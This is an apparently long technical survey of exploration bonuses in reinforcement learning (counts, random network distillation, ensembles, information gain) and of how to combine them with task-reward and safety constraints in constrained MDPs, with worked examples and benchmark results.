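The coin-flip method is weak on images unlike anything in the training data, because the network's output for them tends to be near zero, which would mean a very high count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second, fixed network with random weights, scaled so that a new image starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. They compared the estimates with true counts in a grid world that the agent saw only as images. The coin-flip bonus followed 1/√n closely, while PixelCNN gave the same bonus to states the agent had visited once and states it had visited 25 times. *Count Counts* (2025) applies count-based bonuses outside games and robots, to reasoning in language models.

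### Prediction error and the noisy television

Another family of methods estimates novelty from prediction error instead of counts. The agent trains a model to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, and receives the squared prediction error as a bonus. Models usually predict worst where they have the least data, so the error is large in new places and falls as the agent explores them.

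However, a prediction can be wrong for reasons other than a lack of data. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists three: the outcome may be random, the model may be too simple or lack necessary information, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. Only error from a lack of data shows that the agent can learn something by returning to a state.

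Random outcomes cause what researchers call the noisy-television problem. Suppose that there is a screen in the robot's room that turns black or white at random at every step, and score white as 1 and black as 0. After watching n steps, the robot predicts the average of what it has seen. Its expected squared error on the next step is

0.25 + 0.25/n.

The 0.25 term comes from the screen's randomness, and watching for longer does not reduce it. The 0.25/n term is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen only n steps. After 100 steps the error is 0.2525, of which only about 1% is epistemic. A door that always opens when the robot pushes it soon earns no bonus, while the screen keeps earning one, so a robot that maximises prediction error ends up in front of the screen.

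The same problem can arise when no one has added a television to the environment. Burda and colleagues trained an agent with a prediction-error bonus on a version of the game Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway, it could not predict whether its next step would take it into the other room, so its prediction error stayed high.

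Counts still work under this kind of randomness as long as the states recur. The agent at the doorway keeps seeing the same two rooms, so their counts go up however unpredictable the crossing is. Counts of observations also fail when a screen shows a new picture every time, because no picture is ever counted twice. Viteri and colleagues prove a related result for a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring. At the start, the agent either inspects the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display of random digits and colours, or leaves the display on and never finds out. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises their pseudo-count bonus skips the inspection.

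### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), by Burda and colleagues, keeps the prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. A neural network with random weights, called the target, turns each observation into a list of numbers and is never trained. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce these numbers for the observations the agent encounters. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

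The target network's outputs are arbitrary, but they depend only on the observation, so the same observation always has the same correct output. The doorway in Montezuma's Revenge therefore stops producing a bonus, because the predictor has already been trained on whichever room the agent ends up in. If the predictor has the same architecture as the target, it can also represent the target exactly, which removes the error that an overly simple model would cause.

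In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target even in states the agent has never visited, and the bonus would disappear too soon. Burda and colleagues tested for this on images of handwritten digits by training the predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The error on unseen examples of that digit fell steadily as the predictor trained on more of them, so ordinary training did not generalise too far.

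An RND bonus has no natural unit. Its size depends on the random weights, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of its spread to keep its scale steady. No theorem establishes how fast it should fall with repeated visits. In the grid world of Lobel and colleagues, the bonus varied widely among states with equal counts and fell faster than 1/√n for states with high counts. The initial bonus is also uneven, because the untrained predictor is closer to the target for some observations than for others. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reduces this unevenness by using several random targets. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus will shrink. The calculation assumes that different states have independent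 targets, which may not hold for similar states.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Much of this work used Montezuma's Revenge as its test, a game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. Before 2016, most published agents scored close to zero and saw only a few of the 24 rooms on the first level. The pseudo-count agent of Bellemare and colleagues consistently got through 15 rooms after 50 million frames of play, and one run reached 6,600 points.

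RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations by human players or access to the game's internal state. Burda and colleagues reported these average scores at the end of training:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with an RND bonus | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier result in the comparison | 3,700 |
| Same learning algorithm with no bonus | 2,497 |
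| Agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation | 400 |

The best single run of the RND agent visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level and scored 17,500. An agent that pursued only the bonus, with no access to the game's score, still found as many as 21 rooms. These results took a lot of play, about two billion frames in most experiments. The RND agent was also poor at planning far ahead. To finish the level, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for using them earlier, and the agent did this only rarely and by accident.

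Later systems scored much higher. Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, stores the places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further, and it averaged more than 43,000 points. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which combines several kinds of novelty bonus, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, including this one. The game is no longer a good way to rank bonuses. Lobel and colleagues found that coin-flip counts, PixelCNN and RND performed about equally well on the standard version, and that coin-flip counts beat RND only on a more random version. They also suspect that researchers have tuned their methods to this game, so high scores on it are not enough to establish whether bonuses help across many tasks.

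### The elliptical bonus

Prediction error mixes ignorance with noise. If the quantity to be learned is a weighted sum of known features, the agent can calculate its ignorance separately. Let φ(s,a) be a list of numbers that describes taking action a in state s, and suppose that the expected reward is the sum of these numbers multiplied by unknown weights. After each visit, the agent adds the product φφᵀ to a matrix Λ, which starts as a small constant κ times the identity matrix. The bonus is

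b(s,a) = β √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)).

The elliptical bonus follows from the formula for Bayesian linear regression that *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) starts from. If the rewards have noise of variance σ², and the κ in Λ is σ² divided by the variance of the agent's prior beliefs about the weights, then the standard deviation of the predicted reward is σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The bonus is called elliptical because the weights that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipse (an ellipsoid if there are more than two), and the bonus measures its width in the direction of φ.

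Ordinary counts are the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Each visit then adds 1 to that pair's diagonal entry in Λ. After n visits the entry is n + κ, and the bonus is β/√(n + κ), which is approximately β/√n when n is large.

With shared features, the bonus extends to places the agent has not visited. Take two features, κ = 1, β = 1 and 99 visits to a state with features (1, 0), so that Λ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal:

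| Features | Visits | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 99 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.05 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 |

The agent has never visited the state with features (0.5, 0), but the state gets almost no bonus because its reward depends only on a weight the agent already knows well. A density model might still treat the state as novel. Osband and colleagues use a linear problem of this kind to show that a bonus based on how often similar states occur can have little to do with what the agent is uncertain about.

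The formula does not include what the agent observes after an action. If the features describe the act of watching the random screen, the bonus for watching falls as 1/√n, whatever the screen shows, but if they describe the picture on the screen, new pictures can still attract the agent. The method also relies on the designer to supply the right features. If two corners of a room have the same features, they get the same bonus, even if only one contains a glass cabinet.

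### Disagreement between models

For more complicated environments, researchers approximate the same calculation. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts smooth functions and gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which grows with distance from the data. The calculation is exact, but the computation required grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data requires a thousand times as much computation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) reduces the computation by using a representative subset of the data. In another version, called a deep kernel, a neural network first compresses the input.

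An ensemble is cheaper. The agent trains several neural networks to predict the next state and compares their predictions. Where it has plenty of data the networks agree, and elsewhere they tend to differ. The simplest bonus is the variance of their predictions. Caron and colleagues use the expected information gain, which for an ensemble equals

(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions).

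Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If every network in the ensemble gives the random screen a 50 percent chance of turning white, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the bonus, which is the difference between the two, is 0. If instead half of the networks put the chance at 90 percent and half at 10 percent, the average is still 50 percent, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The bonus is then 0.53 bits, because at least half of the networks must be wrong and another observation would help to show which. Noise that all the networks agree on adds nothing to the bonus, so the agent no longer gets a bonus for watching the television once it has learned that the screen is random.

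*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for slot machines whose payouts the agent observes with error. In that setting, the bonus depends on how much the agent can gain by acting well on its observations. More observation noise never raises the bonus, because an agent with clean observations could always add the noise itself. The variance-based bonus in UCBVI does grow with randomness, because it has to cover the error in an average, but it too shrinks with every visit.

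Caron and colleagues prove that their information-gain bonus fades to zero as data accumulate, as long as the agent's prior does not rule out the environment's true dynamics. The bonus fades more slowly with more inputs. At the rate they derive for a Gaussian process and fairly smooth dynamics (a smoothness of 2 in their notation), halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data with 2 inputs and 4,096 times as much with 20.

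The information-gain bonus was tested in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with added noise that increased with the car's speed and towards the valley floor. Information gain fell towards zero during training, while prediction error and plain entropy levelled off well above it. An agent that used its model to plan 100 steps ahead and pursued information gain reached the goal within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. With plain entropy as the bonus, the same planner reached it in 8 of 20. Planning mattered as much as the choice of bonus. In a version with constant noise, agents that did not plan and only added the bonus to past experience never reached the goal within 1,000 steps, whichever bonus they used. On a chain of 50 states, Gaussian processes and deep kernels did only slightly better than an ensemble, which suggests that the ensemble,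 an approximation that needs less computation, is often good enough.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree about states the agent has never visited. If the agent has never received a reward, they may all learn to predict zero everywhere, and the disagreement disappears. Osband and colleagues prevent this by adding a different fixed random function to each network. Training makes the sums agree where there are data, and the random functions keep them different elsewhere. They prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure reproduces the exact Bayesian uncertainty if the ensemble members also train on suitably perturbed data. They warn against the popular shortcut of dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the predictions vary. That variation is the same whether each observation occurs once or a thousand times in the data,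 so it cannot replace a count.

### Learning progress and its limits

Despite these methods, Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call reliable exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. Bonuses that estimate epistemic uncertainty eventually lead the agent away from noise, but it may need a great deal of data to tell noise from novelty, and it wastes much of its time on noise until then. They say RND has this drawback.

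Their alternative is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions. After each update of its prediction model, the agent compares the model's error on a new observation with the error that the previous version would have made. A second network estimates that earlier error, because a comparison based on a single sample can be negative even when the agent has learned. On the random screen, the error is about the same before and after an update, so the bonus is near zero almost from the start. In tests with added noise, the agent visited more of a 3D maze and earned more reward in Atari games than agents with earlier bonuses. The proof that links the bonus to information gain assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere.

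Even a bonus that ignores noise may not lead the agent to learn as much as it could. Viteri and colleagues analyse rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs, including one that adds up the absolute changes in its belief in each possibility. Suppose there are two possibilities. If the agent's belief in one of them goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again, the total reward is 1.8. If it goes straight from 0.5 to certainty, the reward is only 1. Some forms of information gain also give less informative policies a higher reward. The total information gained, with no discount for later steps, avoids this problem when there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each of them some probability from the start. Any policy that gathers strictly more evidence then has a strictly higher total. But this result concerns policies that maximise the total exactly, which an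 agent that is still learning may not find.

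## How a bonus changes what the agent learns to do

An agent with an exploration bonus maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, and the policy with the highest sum may not be the one that earns the most task reward. Let B(π) be the expected total bonus in an episode and β the weight that the designers give it. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises

R(π) + βB(π),

although its designers care only about R(π). Researchers call the resulting error the bias of the bonus.

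### When the detour pays

In the earlier example, without the glass cabinet, the robot can take a short route with ten steps and 10 points or a long one with eighteen steps and 6 points. Suppose it already knows both routes but still collects a bonus of β/√n per step on its nth trip along a route. With β = 1, the first trip along the short route is worth 10 + 10 = 20 points, and the first trip along the long one is worth 6 + 18 = 24. The robot therefore takes the long route and gives up 4 points of task reward.

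This bias disappears because the bonus shrinks with every trip. If the robot always picks the route with the higher sum, it takes the long route 12 times in the first 100 episodes and 19 times in the first 10,000. It never takes the long route more than 20 times, because the bonus on a 21st trip would be less than the 4 points. Doubling β raises this maximum from 20 trips to 80.

Caron and colleagues prove more generally that, as their information-gain bonus fades, the value of a policy with the bonus included converges to its value for the task alone. With a prediction-error bonus, the bias can last. If the random screen is visible from every tile of the long route, its irreducible error of 0.25 per step adds 4.5 points to every trip. The long route is always worth at least 10.5, while the short route's total falls towards 10, so the robot eventually takes the long route permanently.

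New sights can have the same effect as noise. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small map where the agent earns 1 point for every step it spends at a goal at the top. A corridor at the bottom contains coloured dots that move to random places at the start of each episode. An agent with an RND bonus kept returning to the dots and earned less than an agent with no bonus.

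Even a bonus that fades may still affect the agent's behavior when training ends. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy in a 40-by-40 grid, enough to show them where the goal was. The agent without a bonus quickly learned the best route, while the agent with a bonus kept exploring. They also found that the bonus was slow to produce exploration. The bonus changes with every visit, but the agent usually updates its policy only between episodes, so the agent may go to the most novel square and stay there until the episode ends. Many algorithms also store each bonus with the experience that earned it and keep learning from that value after it is out of date.

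### Gains on one game, losses on others

Papers that introduce a new bonus often also change the learning algorithm and the length of training, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) held both fixed by adding each bonus to the same algorithm, Rainbow, and training every agent for 200 million frames. The bonuses were RND, two kinds of pseudo-count, and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards errors in predicting the next observation. For comparison, they ran one agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions and another, NoisyNets, that explored through noise in its network's weights. They tuned the bonus methods on Montezuma's Revenge alone, then tested them on five other hard exploration games and four easy ones.

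The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent with random actions did poorly, the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points, and the older of the two pseudo-counts reached 5,000. On the other hard games, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between bonuses and random actions, though random actions did much better in Gravitar. On the easy games, pseudo-counts did worse than random actions in every game except Seaquest, while RND and ICM only matched random actions. NoisyNets, which maximises the true game score, gave the most consistent results.

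The benchmark is weaker evidence against RND than against the pseudo-counts. It tested the RND bonus without other techniques that had mattered a great deal in the original paper, and it trained for a tenth as long. Tuning on a single game also puts every bonus at a disadvantage on other games, although this was common practice and partly what the benchmark was meant to test. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games came mostly from better learning algorithms.

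Newer comparisons on more games found similar results. Chen and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games with a different learning algorithm, PPO, using at least five runs per game. An agent with an RND bonus had an estimated 0.49 probability of outscoring one without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so across the games the bonus was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. In simulated robot control, Whitney and colleagues found that a pseudo-count bonus clearly harmed learning on two of four standard tasks and made little difference on the other two. On versions of the same tasks with sparse rewards, it helped on two and hurt on two.

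*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a bonus leads to when there is no competing task reward. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes with no assigned goal or score. Agents trained for a million steps, some with a bonus for visiting varied states (entropy) and others with a novelty bonus based on RND. The adults explored more than both kinds of agent on all five measures, which covered the map and achievements such as making a pickaxe. The agents with the novelty bonus did about as well as the children, except that they saw less of the map.

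The agents with the entropy bonus scored lower on entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues measured entropy over things a player can directly affect, such as the inventory, but the bonus also counted meaningless variation in the agents' input. Adults who achieved more also scored higher on entropy, information gain and empowerment (how much a player's actions determine what happens next). Among the children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain, perhaps because they tried many actions that had no effect. The samples are small, and people bring a lifetime of experience to the game. More than half of the adults and three quarters of the children had also played Minecraft. No agent was trained with an empowerment bonus, so it is unknown from this study whether one would close the gap between agents and people.

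### One policy to explore and another to perform

The most direct remedy is to train the policy that designers intend to use without the bonus. Whitney and colleagues' DEEP algorithm trains a task policy on the task reward alone and an exploration policy on the bonus alone, both from the same stored experience. Because the exploration policy never has to perform the task, the algorithm can update it quickly and recalculate the bonuses at each update, which avoids learning from outdated ones.

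During training, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the product of the two policies' probabilities:

| Action | Task policy | Exploration policy | Product | Probability during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Straight on | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The agent mostly goes straight ahead, which is novel and still plausible for the task. Actions the task policy almost never takes stay rare, no matter how novel they are.

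Whitney and colleagues compared DEEP with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control that explores by keeping its actions partly random. Over the eight control tasks, DEEP never did worse than SAC alone and learned much faster where rewards were sparse. In a long hallway with a reward of 0.1 near the start and 1.0 at the far end, SAC learned to collect only the smaller reward, while DEEP found the larger one. DEEP did worse than SAC when the only goal was a tiny spot close to the start, because random movement found the spot sooner than a systematic search of the hallway. The gain also depends on having a separate policy, since a variant that estimated task reward and bonus separately but trained one policy on their sum never beat the ordinary bonus.

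DEEP keeps the bonus from distorting the final policy, but the exploration policy still influences every action during training, so a robot could still break things while it learns.

### Tuning the weight automatically

Another approach keeps a single policy and adjusts β during training. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, add an information-gain bonus to algorithms such as SAC. They could not simply prescribe how much information the agent should gather, because the right amount depends on the task and on what the agent's model has already learned. Instead they compare the current policy with a copy of it that lags behind. If I(π) is the information gain expected from the current policy's actions and Ī the gain expected from the copy's, the weight follows the rule

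β ← max(0, β + α(Ī − I(π))),

with α again a step size. This is the multiplier rule for a safety budget turned round, with a minimum for exploration in place of a maximum for cost. If the copy's actions promise 0.5 bits and the current policy's only 0.3, β goes up. Both figures fall as the agent learns, so the required amount of exploration falls with them.

Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on tasks where they penalized the agent for large movements. Agents that explore at random often learn to stay still in such tasks, because the penalty for moving is immediate and the benefit comes later. SAC struggled with the penalty, especially when balancing a pole on a cart and when walking. The version with the tuned bonus performed best, even against agents that only explored for the first quarter of training. It learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps. On a simulated humanoid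 robot, it beat SAC at walking and running but took slightly longer to learn to stand, which requires little exploration.

The method needs extra computation, mainly for the ensemble of models that estimates information gain. The theory is also weaker than the experiments. Sukhija and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds only in bandit problems, for a simpler variant that switches between exploring and exploiting. For the main method, they prove convergence to the best policy for task reward and bonuses combined. The rule for β sets no lower limit on task reward, so the method may reduce the bias in practice but does not rule it out.

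### Requiring that the bonus cost no task reward

Chen and colleagues write such a limit into the problem. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), solves

maximise R(π) + βB(π) subject to R(π) = maxπ′ R(π′),

where π′ ranges over all policies. The agent may collect as much bonus as it likes, provided that it earns as much task reward as the best policy for the task. In the room, only the short route qualifies, and the bonus could at most decide between equally good ways of walking it.

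Since nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, EIPO trains a second policy π′ on task reward alone and uses its performance as the standard. Before either policy has found any reward, both earn zero, the constraint has no effect and the bonus drives the agent's behaviour. Once π′ starts to earn reward, π has to keep up. A multiplier λ turns this into

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, min over π′ of (1 + λ)R(π) + βB(π) − λR(π′).

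For a given λ, the policy π maximises the first two terms, in which task reward counts 1 + λ times. The inner minimisation over π′ simply finds the policy with the highest task reward, because R(π′) has a minus sign. The multiplier then follows

λ ← max(0, λ − α(R(π) − R(π′))).

λ rises when the policy with the bonus, π, earns less than the policy without it, π′, and falls when π earns more. In the room, with β = 1 and the bonuses at their first-trip values, π starts on the long route and earns 6 points, while π′ earns 10. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.4 per update. After three updates λ is 1.2. The short route is then worth 2.2 × 10 + 10 = 32 and the long one 2.2 × 6 + 18 = 31.2, so the robot switches to the short route. The two policies now earn the same, so λ stops changing.

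Running both policies all the time would require twice as much data, so EIPO alternates between them. In one stage π acts and π′ learns from its experience, and in the next they swap roles. The update weights each action, within fixed limits, according to how much more often one policy takes it than the other. This works only if the two policies stay similar. Switching after every update hurt performance, so the algorithm switches when the current stage stops making progress.

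On the 61 Atari games, EIPO with an RND bonus had a 0.65 probability of outscoring an agent without a bonus, compared with 0.49 for RND alone. It had a 0.59 probability of outscoring an agent whose bonus weight declined on a fixed schedule. In most games λ rose during training, consistent with a declining bonus weight, but in Carnival it fell towards the end and the score jumped. Chen and colleagues also tried several fixed weights for RND on a subset of games and found none that helped consistently.

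These averages could hide losses on the few games where bonuses matter most. Chen and colleagues therefore looked separately at the games where RND beats the agent without a bonus, with scores normalised by that agent's performance:

| Method | Mean score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| RND with normalised task reward | 427 | 87 to 852 |
| RND with declining weight | 384 | 84 to 753 |
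| Two policies kept similar, no constraint | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 |

EIPO preserves the benefit of the bonus on these games, but the intervals are too wide to suggest that EIPO increases it. The fourth method also trains a task policy and a bonus policy and keeps them close together, but it lacks EIPO's constraint and lost nearly all of the gain.

EIPO's results were less consistent with an ICM bonus, possibly because its settings suited RND. EIPO also did poorly when Sukhija and colleagues combined it with SAC on their tasks with a movement penalty. The weight of the bonus quickly fell to zero, and the agent stopped exploring. This probably happened because exploration immediately lowers reward in these tasks, so the policy with the bonus gets less reward than the one without it, and λ rises before exploration can lead to higher reward.

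EIPO's constraint protects task performance but not safety. In the room, it allows only the short route, on which the robot hits the glass cabinet in one crossing out of five. The mathematics is the same as in a CMDP, so designers can constrain the expected cost C(π) instead. They cannot simply impose both limits, because no policy in the room stays within a safety budget of 0.05 and earns the full 10 points. Task reward should instead be compared with that of the best policy within the budget, which earns 7.

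## Keeping the bonus in the objective and adding a cost constraint

The simplest way to combine a bonus with a safety budget is to put the bonus in the objective and the budget in a constraint:

maximise R(π) + βB(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The agent adds the bonus to the task reward but not to the cost, so the size of the bonus doesn't change the cost budget. In practice, the agent learns one value estimate for reward plus bonus and another for cost, and a multiplier λ sets how much weight the second gets relative to the first.

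### A multiplier against a large bonus

In the room with the glass cabinet, the short route earns 10 points at an expected cost of 0.2, and the long route earns 6 points at no cost. Suppose the robot already knows the long route well, so only the short route earns a bonus, worth 30/√n points on the nth trip. The budget is 0.05 and the multiplier's step size is 60, as before.

In the first episode λ is 0, so the short route is worth 10 + 30 = 40 points and the long one 6. The robot takes the short route, which exceeds the budget by 0.15, and the update gives λ = 0 + 60 × 0.15 = 9. In the second episode the bonus is down to 21.2 and the penalty is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, which leaves the short route at 29.4. The robot takes it again, and λ keeps rising:

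| Episode | λ | Bonus on the short route | Short route after penalty | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 6 | Short |
| 2 | 9 | 21.2 | 29.4 | 6 | Short |
| 4 | 27 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 6 | Short |
| 8 | 63 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 6 | Short |
| 9 | 72 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 6 | Long |

With the bonus, the robot switches after eight trips instead of three, and the expected number of collisions before the switch rises from 0.6 to 1.6. If the bonus stayed at 30, as a prediction-error bonus can when outcomes are random, the robot would make 19 trips before λ passed 170 and it switched. It would then settle at one short-route trip every four episodes, which exactly meets the budget. So the multiplier enforces the budget in the long run whatever the size of the bonus, but a larger bonus causes more unsafe episodes before then. With the decaying bonus, a fixed penalty of 30, which is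 enough without a bonus, would allow 224 trips and about 45 collisions.

Researchers have tried to shorten the delay. The Berkeley thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports much more stable training on Safety Gym tasks with PID Lagrangian methods, which also adjust λ for the size and rate of change of the current violation. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a penalty before the agent reaches the limit. Its barrier term acts like a multiplier equal to 1/(M(d − C(π))), capped at M, so it grows as the expected cost C(π) approaches the budget d. The method also adds a small bonus near the limit for actions that reduce cost.

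In the room with M = 30 and no exploration bonus, the best policy under the barrier has an expected cost of 0.048, just inside the budget. But with a constant bonus of 30 points on the short route, it takes a multiplier of 170 to keep the robot off that route. The barrier never goes above 30, so the best policy is to take the short route every time. Designers who use this barrier with an exploration bonus therefore have to choose M based on the largest bonus they expect.

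### Optimism about cost as well as reward

So far the robot has known C(π) exactly. In an unknown environment it has to estimate the cost from the same limited experience as the reward. Efroni and colleagues extended UCBVI to this case with an algorithm called OptCMDP-bonus. Before each episode, it estimates the average reward r̂, the average cost ĉ and the transition probabilities from past visits. It then computes a bonus b(s,a) that covers the uncertainty in all three and solves the CMDP as if each action had

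reward r̂(s,a) + b(s,a) and cost ĉ(s,a) − b(s,a).

Subtracting the bonus from the estimated cost, ĉ, makes rarely tried actions look safer than the estimate alone would. The algorithm does this to keep the best permitted policy, π*, among the candidates. If it used ĉ without the subtraction, a few unlucky collisions early on could rule out π*, and the agent might never collect the data to correct the mistake.

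The room gives an idea of what this optimism costs. Suppose that the measured collision rate on the short route is 0.2 throughout and that the algorithm subtracts the 95 percent margin, √(ln 20 / 2n), after n trips:

| Trips so far | Margin | Optimistic cost | Share of episodes on the short route | True cost above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | below 0 | 100% | 0.150 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.078 | 64% | 0.079 |
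| 400 | 0.06 | 0.139 | 36% | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.188 | 27% | 0.003 |

The robot takes the short route on each of its first 67 trips and has about 13 collisions. After that, it mixes the routes so that the optimistic cost is exactly 0.05, and the true excess shrinks at roughly the same rate as the margin.

The general proof follows the same pattern. Let Vₖ be the optimistic value of the policy πₖ in episode k, and Ĉₖ its optimistic cost. The algorithm only chooses policies with Ĉₖ ≤ d, and Vₖ is at least R(π*), so

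R(π*) − R(πₖ) ≤ Vₖ − R(πₖ)

C(πₖ) − d ≤ C(πₖ) − Ĉₖ.

Both right-hand sides are estimation errors, and each is at most a constant times the expected sum of the bonuses over the episode, plus smaller terms. The bonuses shrink as 1/√n, so their sum over K episodes is of order √K, as it was for UCBVI, and regret and constraint violation therefore grow at the same rate. Because the inequalities hold in each episode separately and their right-hand sides are never negative, the √K bound also applies to strong violation, in which safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones.

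The bound has a large constant. UCBVI caps its estimates at H, the highest possible total, but Efroni and colleagues found no simple way to build such a cap into the linear program that solves the CMDP. Without one, the optimistic cost in the 20-tile corridor could fall to about −1,800, although true totals lie between 0 and 20. The part of the bound that does not depend on K is about 5 billion there, ignoring logarithms and constant factors. The same part is about 340,000 for OptCMDP, a related algorithm that searches over all plausible transition rules instead of using a bonus for them. However, the bonus version needs much less computation, since its linear program has on the order of 800 variables for the corridor instead of 16,000.

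### Violations that safe episodes hide

A linear program of this kind is impractical for large problems, so most systems in use have a multiplier instead. For multiplier methods, Efroni and colleagues prove only the weaker bound on total constraint violation, which lets safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes this weakness to oscillation, which keeps individual policies from settling near the budget.

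In the bonus example, such a total stays small while strong violation grows large. Each episode adds 60 × (C(π) − d) to λ, so λ/60 is the running total of violations minus unused budget. This total reaches 72/60 = 1.2 after the first eight trips. As the bonus fades, λ drifts back towards 20, and by the 10,000th trip on the short route the running total is at most about 0.5. By then, strong violation has reached 10,000 × 0.15 = 1,500.

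*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem in simulation. The simulation used a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which actions with high rewards tended to break the constraint. The ordinary multiplier method kept violating the constraint throughout the run, although its average error shrank. A larger step size made the oscillations faster but not smaller.

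Their solution changes both halves of the method. The agent gets a small reward, with weight τ, for the entropy of its policy, so it shifts gradually between actions instead of jumping from one to another. The multiplier loses a small fraction of its value at every update:

λ ← (1 − ατ)λ + α(C(π) − d),

with λ kept between zero and a fixed maximum. This rule comes to rest when C(π) − d = τλ. In the room without a bonus, and with τ = 0.0001, that happens at a λ of about 20 and an expected cost of 0.052. The robot then takes the short route with probability 0.26 in every episode, where the ordinary method alternates between the two routes. The remaining excess of 0.002 comes from τ, so the algorithm uses a smaller τ when it has more episodes to learn from.

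To learn in an unknown CMDP, Müller and colleagues add count-based bonuses for the rewards, the constraint and the entropy term. They prove that regret and violation over K episodes grow no faster than K to the power 0.93, even when better episodes aren't allowed to cancel out worse ones. This was the first such guarantee for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and the multiplier together. It means that the share of episodes that exceed the budget by any given amount shrinks to zero. But that share can shrink very slowly, because the bound allows 72 times as much violation over a hundred times as many episodes, compared with 10 times at a rate of √K. In simulations, with settings chosen by experiment, the method did better than the theory predicts. The later algorithm by Zuo and colleagues improves on both rates.

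### Exploring with no task at all

In larger environments, neural networks replace the tables of counts and cost estimates. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, tested the constraint with exploration as the whole objective. Their agent receives no task reward. It maximises the entropy of the states it visits, which is highest when it spreads its time evenly over them, while keeping the expected total cost within d. The method, constrained entropy maximization, estimates this entropy from the distance between each visited state and its nearest neighbours, so it needs no density model.

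After each batch of episodes, the algorithm updates the multiplier using the costs the agent incurred. It then improves the policy within a trust region, which limits how far one update can move the policy. Within that limit, data from the old policy still predict fairly well what the new one will do.

Yang and Spaan ran each method ten times in five environments, from a flat map with a hazard in the middle to a simulated car that has to press buttons among moving obstacles. An agent that maximised entropy without a constraint explored widely but exceeded the cost limit. Two agents that kept their actions random under a constraint, one of them with an added novelty bonus, became safe but explored poorly on the flat map and in the two hardest environments. Only the agent that maximised entropy under a constraint ended training with both broad exploration and costs within the limit.

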